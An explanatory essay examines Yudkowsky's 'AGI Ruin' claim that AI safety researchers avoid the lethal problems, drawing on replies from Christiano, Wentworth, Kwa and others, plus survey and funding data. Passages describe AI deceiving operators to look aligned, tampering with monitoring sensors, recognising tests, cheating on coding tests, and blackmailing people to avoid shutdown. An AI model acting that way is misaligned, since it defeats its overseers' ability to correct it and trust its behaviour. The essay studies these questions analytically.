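# Yudkowsky's claim in "AGI Ruin" that AI safety research avoids the hard problems

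## What Section C of "AGI Ruin" says

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He posted it on 5 June on LessWrong, a forum he also founded. It lists 43 numbered reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Sections A and B cover the danger and the technical difficulties. Section C, the last seven points, is about people: AI safety researchers, their funders, and the organisations that ought to have a plan. Yudkowsky argues there that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed, but makes no real headway on the problems that decide whether anyone survives. Paul Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and agreed in part.

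Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky calls an alignment problem lethal if failing to solve it before AI becomes powerful enough would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept an AGI that carries out one huge engineering task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. He guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. But nobody has that textbook, and he sees no sign that today's researchers will work out its contents in time. His case therefore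 depends a good deal on what those researchers are like.

### Two premises from the earlier sections

In point 3 Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system so capable that it kills everyone if it is misaligned. He grants that developers can experiment on weaker systems and learn from them, but past that threshold a bad enough mistake would leave no survivors to learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. In point 4 he argues that one cautious developer cannot simply wait, because he supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too.

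Yudkowsky expects that many of the worst faults of strong AI systems will not show up in weaker ones, which limits what experiments on weaker systems can reveal. His example in point 13 is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned and so deceives its operators. If we guess, for want of better information, that this fault appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, then roughly half of those problems first appear after it, in systems that may already be hiding things. Point 14 describes a harder case. An AI faces a real choice about overthrowing its makers only once it expects to win, and a laboratory imitation of that choice would at best resemble it faintly.

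He does allow that researchers could remedy this by deliberately provoking the later problems early. For that to help, they would have to foresee the problems, reproduce them in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still hold in the real case. He calls foreseeing and reproducing them "possibly kinda hard".

Researchers in most sciences make progress by trying things and learning whether they worked. If both premises hold, alignment researchers can't do this for the result that matters most, and they have to judge much of their work by argument. If the premise about weaker systems is wrong, and most of the dangerous faults appear early in a form people can study, then researchers can test their ideas and much of Section C loses its support.

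### The points in order

Section C opens, in point 37, by describing how a young scientist or entrepreneur takes on a hard problem, ignores the warnings of the field's veterans, fails, and eventually becomes a cynical veteran too. Sometimes a field is so new that it has no veterans. Yudkowsky's example is the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, whose proposers thought a well-chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Their optimism led to disappointment, but when a problem is lethal, the first big failure kills the optimists and everyone else, so nobody lives to become a cynic. Yudkowsky therefore advises people who can predict that experience would make them more pessimistic to become more pessimistic now.

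Point 38 contains the main accusation. Yudkowsky writes that the field "does not appear to me" to be productive on its lethal problems, then says without qualification that those problems are out of reach and that the people in the field are the ones who went to work there anyway. Almost all of them, he writes, work on problems that let them look successful and put out a paper saying so. If this also brings in funding, he sees little reason for them to take on something far more unpleasant at which they will fail. This is a selection effect, since the pattern comes from who enters, stays and gets funded, without anyone intending it. He separately charges that the field lacks a "recognition function", or a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. A billion dollars would therefore produce mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress was happening elsewhere. The first charge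 could be true without the second, since researchers might choose easy problems and know that they were doing so. Point 38 supports both charges only with his own judgement of the field, and gives no examples of papers or grants.

Yudkowsky spends the next three points explaining why he doubts that the field can find better people. In point 39 he writes that he worked out the lethal problems with "the null string as input" (a programmer's term for an empty piece of text), and that he finds it hard to hope for real alignment work from someone who waited for a persuasive argument. He admits that he does not understand the ability to find these problems unaided and cannot train it into others, but says it "probably relates to" security mindset, the habit of looking unprompted for ways one's own design could fail. When a commenter on the post questioned the null string, he revised it to a "nearly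 empty string of uncommon social inputs" and named five writers on future technology, among them Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, who had pointed him to the subject. This is a real concession, because if he also needed some pointing, he differs only in degree from a recruit who has read his arguments.

In point 40, Yudkowsky argues that paying famous talent $5 million apiece would not produce great alignment work. He is referring to people with "legible accomplishments", ones that outsiders can easily see and judge, in fields with tight feedback loops, where it quickly becomes clear whether a result is good. He thinks such people might not do equally great work without those loops, and that they chose a field where their talent would show, which may not be where humanity most needed it. In his view, they also probably lack the ability described in point 39, simply because it is rare, and probably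 do not know where the real difficulties lie. He adds that funders cannot tell good work from bad unless he stands over their shoulders, which he does not have the stamina to do.

Yudkowsky concedes that highly talented people, especially those still in their twenties who are truly interested and have done the reading, have better odds of making a core contribution than a random person off the street. He would also have "more hope - not significant hope" in a credible promise to pay big money for good work after it is done, kept separate from grants to people who might produce some later. But he argues in point 38 that the field cannot recognise good work, so someone outside it would have to judge which work earns the money.

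In point 41, Yudkowsky says that reading the essay cannot make someone a core alignment researcher. A core researcher is someone who could have written the list from scratch, without prompting, rather than someone who merely agrees with it. He is certain that some of his analysis is mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction, and he thinks finding those mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. He says nobody else wrote it in the five years or so when he was busy with other things. He allows that others may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, though he is not particularly hopeful that this is true. He had tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and he sees it as a bad sign for the world that he still had to write the list.

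Point 42 turns from researchers to plans. "There's no plan," Yudkowsky writes. He says a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier. In this world, he says, every candidate plan fails as soon as he points out its holes, and most organisations have no plan at all because he has not taken the time to yell at them. Relatively few, he adds, even realise that they should produce a pretend plan to look better. Such a plan could fool those effective altruists who are too modest to trust their own judgment about its gaps. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, and that includes major funders of AI safety.

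Point 43 sketches a world that survives. Its key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that job to others. They started earlier, and half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment and made real progress. When someone there suggests a problem that might one day kill everyone, others respond with a plan for solving it or a reason why it will not happen. In our world, Yudkowsky says, the response is a shrug or a remark that everyone will have to wait for experimental evidence. There are no observed surviving worlds to check this against, so the sketch is best read as his idea of how a competent civilisation would behave. He adds that many of those better worlds die anyway, because the problem is hard to solve on a first try.

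### How the points lean on one another

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about money mostly because he thinks the field has no "recognition function", meaning a way to tell real progress from noise. If even a few funders could reliably pick out good alignment work, they could pay for more of it, and the noise would matter less. He doubts that geniuses from other fields would do good alignment work because they proved themselves where feedback loops were tight, and the need to succeed on the first critical try removes those loops. In point 43, the leaders of a surviving world have the ability he wants from recruits in points 39 and 41, and they use it on their own plans.

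The missing plan is a more independent complaint, because a field full of excellent researchers could still fail to write one, and a small group could write a good one even if most published work was noise. Outsiders can check part of point 42, namely whether organisations have written plans. Accepting the stronger claim, that every existing plan has an obvious and fatal flaw, depends on how far one trusts Yudkowsky's ability to spot such flaws.

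### Legible people and legible problems

In point 40, Yudkowsky uses the word "legible" to describe geniuses in other fields and their achievements. He does not apply it to problems, but others have since done so, which makes Section C easy to misreport. The closest he comes is in point 38, where he describes problems on which researchers can appear to succeed, publish and get funding.

The later usage is clearest in Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. They are then unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do harm, because each solution removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the obscure problems. This argument is about when companies release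 AI systems, whereas point 38 is about researchers' careers. The two overlap on one point, since Wei Dai also expects that problems obscure to leaders are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who then neglect them.

### The 2025 version

MIRI's site has a modified version of the essay, last updated on 21 May 2025. Its Section C is much shorter and omits points 37 and 39 to 41, as well as the separate point about the missing plan. Most of point 38 remains, including the recognition function and the billion dollars, but the harder project is now one that researchers are "likely to fail at" rather than certain to fail at. Part of point 43 also remains, including the string theorists and the sentence that surviving worlds have plans, but not the complaint that one tired man with health problems has to point out everything. This version still includes Yudkowsky's view that more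 money would help little, but omits the argument about recruits.

The new material is a comparison with bridge building. It comes almost word for word from Yudkowsky (2016), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked why this disaster worried Yudkowsky more than others. Yudkowsky compared alignment to launching a rocket, where the stresses are extreme, to sending a probe to Neptune, which has to work the first time because nobody can repair it, and to cryptography, where an intelligent opponent may be searching for any flaw. He wrote that the people trying to build AGI seemed to take less care than ordinary engineers take to keep a bridge standing. He heard some talk about who would end up with the bridge and its pot of gold, and none about how strong the steel had to be. He said their immediate incentives were to make current systems work and to stop robotic cars from running people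 over, which did not force them to solve the harder problems.

The MIRI version leaves out the rocket and the probe and keeps the bridge. The comparison is about people who say their goal is AGI, while point 38, a paragraph later, is about AI safety researchers. These are separate accusations, even where one company employs both groups, because evidence that developers check their systems carelessly would not show that safety researchers choose easy problems. The 2025 text also repeats the claim from the nine-year-old bridge passage that one will "search in vain" for such diligence, without adding anything about how developers had tested their systems in the meantime.

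## Why researchers and funders might settle on easier problems

The first half of point 38 in *AGI Ruin* squeezes an argument into a few lines. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The lethal problems are out of reach.
2. The people who stay in AI safety are those who find something they can do there anyway.
3. Publication and funding reward work that looks successful, whether or not it bears on a lethal problem.
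4. Most of the work therefore goes to other problems.

Yudkowsky puts the first step more strongly than his argument needs. If the lethal problems merely take longer to solve than a grant lasts, people who work on them will still have less to show when the money runs out, and the rest of the argument still follows. The stronger claim weakens his complaint, because if nobody can solve these problems, steering researchers away from them does almost no harm. He half admits this when he says that trying would bring only "marginally more dignity" to a species that dies anyway. The drift toward easier problems does most damage if the hard ones can be solved, so the 2025 edition, in which researchers are only likely to fail, makes a better case for worrying about it.

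Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's confidence that the problems are out of reach rests largely on his own experience of working on them. He argues that society has spent very little effort on alignment in total, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, but Christiano does not take that as much evidence that nobody could. He concludes that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's certainty, but it doesn't show that anyone now knows how to make progress on the problems.

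Christiano also points out that researchers in other areas often choose problems because they look solvable or lie just beyond the reach of existing methods. People took up alignment because it was important, he says, and nobody has made sure that the game is "fair", in the sense that the problem can be solved. Picking a well-posed question close to what they can already do serves scientists well elsewhere, but in alignment it may therefore lead them away from the question that matters.

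He largely agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and relatively few researchers are effectively focused on the technical problems most relevant to survival. He attributes this to people drifting towards whatever is most tractable without being picky about what it helps with, and to low concern for the long-term future. His agreement carries weight because he is an alignment researcher who goes on to list many disagreements with Yudkowsky. But he writes "many" where Yudkowsky writes "almost all", and, like Yudkowsky, he names no projects. His second cause also has little to do with funding. Someone who cares mostly about the harms of present AI systems works on them because they think those harms matter, not because the work is easier than the lethal problems.

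### Alice, Bob and the funding round

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who prefers theoretical approaches, gives a more detailed account of how the drift could happen. He calls it "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The term means working where progress is easy to see rather than where the solution is likely to lie. Wentworth assumes that most of the field does this and refers doubters to earlier posts, so his post explains the pattern but doesn't prove that it exists.

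Alice and Bob are invented newcomers with computer science degrees from a mid-tier university. Each joins a training programme or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its overseers could not detect a false answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible outputs and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to address any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives, but that is very hard to measure, and Bob's outputs are easy to count.

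An invented example shows how strong such a filter could be. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and at each of two funding rounds a funder renews only those with results. In each round, 5% of the people on hard problems have results, compared with 60% of those on easy ones. On average, 5 people are left on the hard problems and 60 on the easy ones after the first round. After the second, the averages are 0.25 and 36, so a field that started out evenly split now works almost entirely on easy problems.

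Everyone in this example acted honestly. The researchers reported what they had, and the funder applied the same rule to all of them. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because 14,400 would have to start on the hard problems for 36 to remain after both rounds.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that success in one round doesn't predict success in the next. If the 5 people who made progress are especially good at hard problems, they may well succeed again, and if the same is true of the 60, the field ends up with 5 people on hard problems and 60 on easier ones. That is still lopsided, but a few good people remain on the hard problems. The second assumption is that the funder drops everyone who comes back without a result. If it also renewed half of the people who failed on hard problems, because they could explain well why their approach had not worked, 52.5% of the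 people working on hard problems would get through each round, and about 28 would remain at the end. Alice, who learned a good deal about why her problem is hard, might have been one of them. So the drift comes partly from what funders count as a result, which they could change.

The arithmetic would be the same even if the easy problems were the ones that determine whether anyone survives. Wentworth grants this about his own model, saying that the easy things may turn out to be the right things to work on.

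Wentworth thinks AI companies filter ideas in much the same way. In his parable, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover or out of honest concern. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, while Paul's, read loosely, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts Paul's view as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The names clearly point to real people, but Wentworth offers no record of such a decision. The parable adds to point 38 the possibility that the researchers at Sam's company could all be working sincerely on the problems that the official theory makes important.

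### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth thinks newcomers tend to move towards easy problems before any funder has judged them, so selection is only part of the explanation. His third character, Carol, is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. In extreme cases nobody would detect the tampering, so nobody could learn from it or train it away. She briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensor feedback altogether. Wentworth says this is the first time she thinks about the real problem, but she sees nowhere to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

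Carol justifies working on an easier problem after she has chosen it, and if someone argues her out of one rationalisation, she will find another. She may say that the hard problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that work on an easier version will make useful marginal progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will then help to solve the harder problems. Most commonly, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

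His account is weakest here, because a researcher who has carefully decided that an easier version is the best first step will say exactly what Carol says. If every reason counts as a rationalisation, no answer could show that someone had not flinched. The one piece of outside support he mentions is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably made a false simplifying assumption and declared the level impossible without it. The workshop makes the flinch believable as a mental habit, but it doesn't show how many alignment researchers have it or which of their simplifications are bad.

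### Is choosing tractable work a mistake?

LessWrong users later review each year's posts. Thomas Kwa appears to have written the harshest of three reviews of Wentworth's post. The forum's summary, *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, lists "Thomas's review of John's postmortem" among the reviews its writer found especially interesting.

Kwa's main reply is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. A researcher with a good chance of solving a modest problem may do more good than one with almost no chance of solving a great one. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim only if solving the modest problem would improve the odds of survival, even slightly. Otherwise, even a 60% chance of solving it would not help. Kwa agrees that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that companies certainly have incentives to think alignment is easy. But he reads most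 of Wentworth's post as a complaint from someone whose taste for physics-like approaches the average researcher does not share.

He also repeats a point Leo Gao made in the comments. In many fields most work is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway, so expecting better of alignment holds it to a very high standard. I think this is a fair reply to anyone who judges the field by its average paper. It is a weaker reply to the invented example, where the filter also removes the few people who do good work. That case depends on how many capable people are still working on the hard problems after several rounds, and neither side gives a count.

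The dispute over who enters the field is more factual. Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he says bring in fairly ordinary science undergraduates who lack the skill to see where to start on the core problems. He would rather recruit physicists. Kwa says Wentworth is wrong about several things anyone could check, including the technical background of participants in MATS, one of the main training programmes. If Kwa is right, the flinching needs another explanation, but the argument about the filter is unaffected because the filter would work on well-qualified people too.

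The other two reviewers, whose names the page does not give, disagree with each other.

One reviewer dismisses the post as armchair psychology about opponents' failings and calls its remedy uninteresting. The other finds the flinching model insightful but objects to treating alignment only as one big problem to confront. This reviewer argues that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without aiming straight at the solution.

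Researchers may also choose different problems because they expect AI to develop differently than Yudkowsky does. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* argued that many of them expect no sudden jump from harmless AI to AI that can destroy the world, but plenty of early evidence of misalignment, and perhaps smaller disasters, before any system can kill everyone. For someone who believes this, learning to oversee today's systems is work on the main problem. The same commenter conceded that many people in the field had not thought about how to secure success overall.

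### What researchers said in 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three work at AE Studio, a company that pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. Nearly all the respondents had seen a post on LessWrong, and AE Studio offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves and then as they thought the community would.

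Respondents generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that current work covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside them. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They also predicted this ranking accurately, so a newcomer could probably have learned quickly which topics colleagues admired.

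Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there feels more direct, tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. This is close to Yudkowsky's accusation, but it is a guess. The survey measured how promising people found each direction, and someone can think the whole field is behind while believing that interpretability is its best chance. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer, since its own approaches would mostly count as theory, the unpopular category. Berg and colleagues warn against concluding that theorists should switch to interpretability.

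The sample leans towards readers of LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's arguments were already familiar. Respondents answered in spring 2024, when most of them did not expect AGI within five years. Their answers don't show how researchers would respond in late 2026.

Funding figures would test the argument more directly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a list of active research programmes, was meant partly to show funders what others had already funded and how much they had spent, but its compilers found this hard. The review does describe a continuing shift from alignment towards control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are wrong, and another shift towards governance. MIRI had become a policy organisation, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours had ranked governance research above technical safety after four years of ranking it below. MIRI's change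 looks rather like Alice's, though an organisation may also turn to policy because it thinks policy will do more good.

### Easy problems and legible ones

In this argument, an easy problem is one on which a researcher can soon show results. That is different from a problem being legible to leaders in the sense of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Any minister can understand that nobody knows whether an AI is reporting what it knows, yet Alice made no progress on that problem. Many technical puzzles that would lead to publishable results would mean nothing to a minister.

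Yudkowsky objects to Bob's work because it achieves nothing that matters, whereas Wei Dai worries about work that succeeds and so removes a reason to delay deployment. Dai therefore prioritizes making hidden problems legible over solving either hidden or legible ones, partly because a solution to a hidden problem is unlikely to be used in deployed AI.

Dai's argument holds only if leaders wait for the visible problems to be solved before deploying, and a commenter doubted that they do. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. If companies deploy anyway, solving a visible problem makes the deployed system somewhat safer without hastening deployment. But then explaining the hidden problems to leaders may not slow them down either. The same commenter raised the possibility that the visible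 problems are mostly the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce talent to the wrong problems.

Work on legible problems may also help solve the less legible ones. Dai paraphrases Christiano as arguing that aligning current models, for instance by training them on people's ratings of their answers, could build the knowledge and skill needed to align much more capable ones. Dai questions how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and asks whether working on still more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable. Another commenter went further and argued that progress on legible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, giving training on human ratings as the main example. But if the argument Dai attributes to Christiano is right, some of Bob's tangible outputs may help solve the problem that Alice gave up on.

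## Whether the field can recognise progress, and what it has achieved

Point 38 of *AGI Ruin* also claims that AI safety has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from apparent progress, so a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise. That sum was hypothetical in 2022, but one funder now expects to commit more than that in 2026 alone.

### How money could buy noise

A drug company learns whether a drug works by giving it to some patients and not to others. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, alignment researchers can't safely run the decisive trial, so they have to rely on substitutes such as benchmarks, toy models and arguments. If a model no longer lies in any test after training, it may have become honest or it may have learned to recognise tests, and its test answers would be the same either way.

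Christiano partly agrees. He accepts that people often settle disputes about method slowly, by seeing what works, and that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He expects researchers to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

Extra money isn't useless just because people are poor at recognising good work. A funder who picked projects at random would get twice as much good work for twice the money, along with twice as much bad work. Yudkowsky's claim that noise would drown out progress also depends on readers having limited time. Suppose a field has 100 papers, 5 of them good, and a laboratory can study only 10. If it chooses at random, it reads 0.5 good papers on average. If money then expands the field to 1,000 papers, of which only 10 are good, the laboratory reads 0.1 good papers on average,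 although twice as many exist.

A crude filter would reverse this. If the laboratory could discard 90% of the bad papers with little effort and keep all the good ones, it would choose from 109 papers and read about 0.9 good ones on average. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the field being very bad at telling good papers from bad, and most of Christiano's objections concern whether it is.

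### What researchers can learn before the critical try

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. Nothing forces a company to deal with these before it builds AGI, and no experiment clearly shows which toy model resembles the real danger. Christiano concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

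The charge is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky grants that developers can experiment on weaker systems. He and Christiano disagree about how much of what developers learn will carry over. Yudkowsky expects a deceptive AI to hide whatever problems come after deception. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, they die anyway, and if they succeed, they can study the problems it was hiding. This is a good answer as long as researchers can tell when they have solved deception, which is the sort of judgement Yudkowsky says the field cannot make.

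In a critical review of Christiano's post for LessWrong's look back at 2022, a reviewer who leans towards theoretical research agreed that experiments can be valuable, but thought they needed a theory that explains how far to extrapolate the results. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, has no such theory. Nobody knows which features of the data and training make a system behave as intended in new situations, so a safety method could fail in a way that no earlier test suggested. The reviewer expected researchers to learn something as they built stronger systems, but feared that they would not learn enough in time.

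Christiano also objects to the way Yudkowsky dismisses whole lines of research. To show that a project is hopeless, one has to rule out every version of it, including versions that future researchers may invent, but Yudkowsky often criticises only one. In point 27 of *AGI Ruin*, for example, he argues that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. That is a good reason not to train against the detector, but researchers could still use it to inspect a finished model.

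The reviewer replied with Yudkowsky's comparison to rocket design, where something important that the designers overlook is much more likely to blow up the rocket than to make it more efficient. Unknown details should therefore make people more worried about a plan, even if nobody can name the detail that will sink it. Both points can be right, because a project that nobody has refuted may deserve funding without being safe to rely on.

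Christiano's objection about checking bears most directly on point 38. He says that in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. If that is true of alignment, a funder who could never have found a solution might still recognise one. The reviewer doubted that informal arguments work this way. People can check a mathematical proof one step at a time, but to judge a complex argument they may first have to learn a new way of thinking, and they can't learn it from a small piece of the argument. An outsider can also check fairly easily whether a researcher ran an experiment correctly, but it is much harder to judge whether the result will hold for a far more capable system, and a recognition function has to cover both.

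### Whose judgement to trust

If the field can't recognise progress, it is unclear why anyone should trust Yudkowsky to notice its absence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's views on how research works are based on neither knowledge of the history of science nor research experience. He also doesn't think MIRI's failures are a good measure of how hard alignment is. He mentions two of Yudkowsky's forecasts that he considers wrong. Yudkowsky expected physicists to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and he thought real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The reviewer, who sides with Yudkowsky on much else, called the Higgs forecast "incredibly biased". Two forecasts are weak evidence about anyone's judgement of alignment research, but Yudkowsky offers little besides his own judgement in point 38.

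In April 2026 a LessWrong user reviewed *AGI Ruin* point by point and concluded that four years of AI progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected early powerful systems to learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, which the user thought was a good description of AI in 2026. The user complained that Yudkowsky's claims often depend on vague words such as "powerful", so results from any existing system can't count against them. One commenter replied that the gap between their records wasn't huge, and that Christiano had made missteps too.

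The reassessment contains almost nothing about points 38 to 43. Its writer was not an alignment researcher, had little interest in those points and felt unqualified to dispute them. The reassessment gives some reason to trust Christiano's view of how AI develops, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's criticism of the field.

### The billion dollars

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field in 2023 but still wanted to spend far more on it. He accepted a generous count of 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and estimated that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven people. He thought barely anyone was working on the core difficulty, which is that people cannot reliably supervise a system whose work they don't understand. But because so little effort had gone into alignment, he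 thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that the problem was unsolvable. He wanted billion-dollar projects with the ambition of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

Aschenbrenner also wanted researchers to look for methods that might plausibly work on superhuman systems and then test them on current ones. His example was an attempt to detect whether a model was being honest without relying on human supervision. A funder could use this approach as a rough way to recognise progress. Testing a method on current systems is an ordinary experiment, but deciding whether it might work on superhuman ones still depends on someone's judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

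Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its funding is growing quickly. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical research alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

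Other funders are growing too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven, with totals of roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Governments and companies also contribute. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant, apparently the same money in dollars.

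None of this shows yet whether Yudkowsky was right, because much of the 2026 money has had little time to produce results. But the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, clearly disagrees with him about what is missing. Its CEO writes in a letter that by early 2025 better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, and that the main bottlenecks were then money and talent, no longer a shortage of useful approaches. The CEO's evidence for the funder's record in AI safety is mostly growth, such as a training programme that began with one group of 5 fellows and now runs several groups of around 100 each year. Yudkowsky could accept these figures, since he never doubted that money would make the field bigger.

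Estimates of how much work remains face the same difficulty. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post, uses rough estimates by AI models to put the total effort on AI safety so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. For comparison, it gives 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe, and over three million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. Its writer guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Someone who thinks alignment needs an abstract breakthrough that hardly anyone is pursuing could accept the estimate of effort so far and still say that most of it was wasted. The writer doubts this view, because safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions and patching the holes. But the 10% to 20% figure assumes that alignment works the same way, so it can't be used as evidence that it does.

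### Better scores on today's models

The best case for real progress comes from recent measurements. Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous earlier in 2025, when several companies' models were lying or cheating on programming tests, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

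Anthropic measures misbehaviour by having one AI try to provoke it in another, while a third judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By that measure, Claude models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one group of failures, including blackmail, to essentially zero.

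Scores could also improve because a model recognises that it is being tested. Leike's team looked inside its models to estimate how much this awareness mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, the team removed a set of training data that had made the model much more aware of being tested. The resulting model was both less aware and less misaligned, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the good scores had come mainly from recognising the tests. Point 27's objection does not apply to this use of interpretability, since the team used it to check a result. Leike could not say whether the same held for other companies' models.

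Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that some researchers had become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

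Garriga-Alonso's reasons are only partly about alignment results. He thinks models absorb human values from their training text, and that developers can fail many times and recover because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, the decisive trial Yudkowsky expects never happens. Better scores can't establish that, because it depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow and how widely they spread.

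Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like raising its score on a test they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both quoted in Transformer, share the worry about superhuman systems. Greenblatt adds that basic methods for supervising stronger AI have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. So the people reporting progress, and some who welcome it, agree with Yudkowsky that the case he cares about remains untested.

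### What would count as progress

Yudkowsky has said that findings about current models barely affect his view. In August 2025, he published his answer to a reporter who had asked about Anthropic's recent safety research, some of which seemed to show Claude scheming. He wrote that he had never expected current alignment methods to work on a superintelligence, so he learned only when the early dangers would appear. He added that the results, even if taken at face value, would not change how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is.

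This position is consistent, but it leaves unclear what the field could show him. If he learns nothing new about superintelligence from bad behaviour in today's models, he can't expect their better behaviour to count for much either. He did not dismiss the research, and he wanted people to keep looking for early signs of danger. He also suggested a way to tell whether Claude was planning or only playing the part of a scheming AI. If it was playing a part, it should notice only the stereotypical opportunities for an AI to protect its goals, and not invent new ones.

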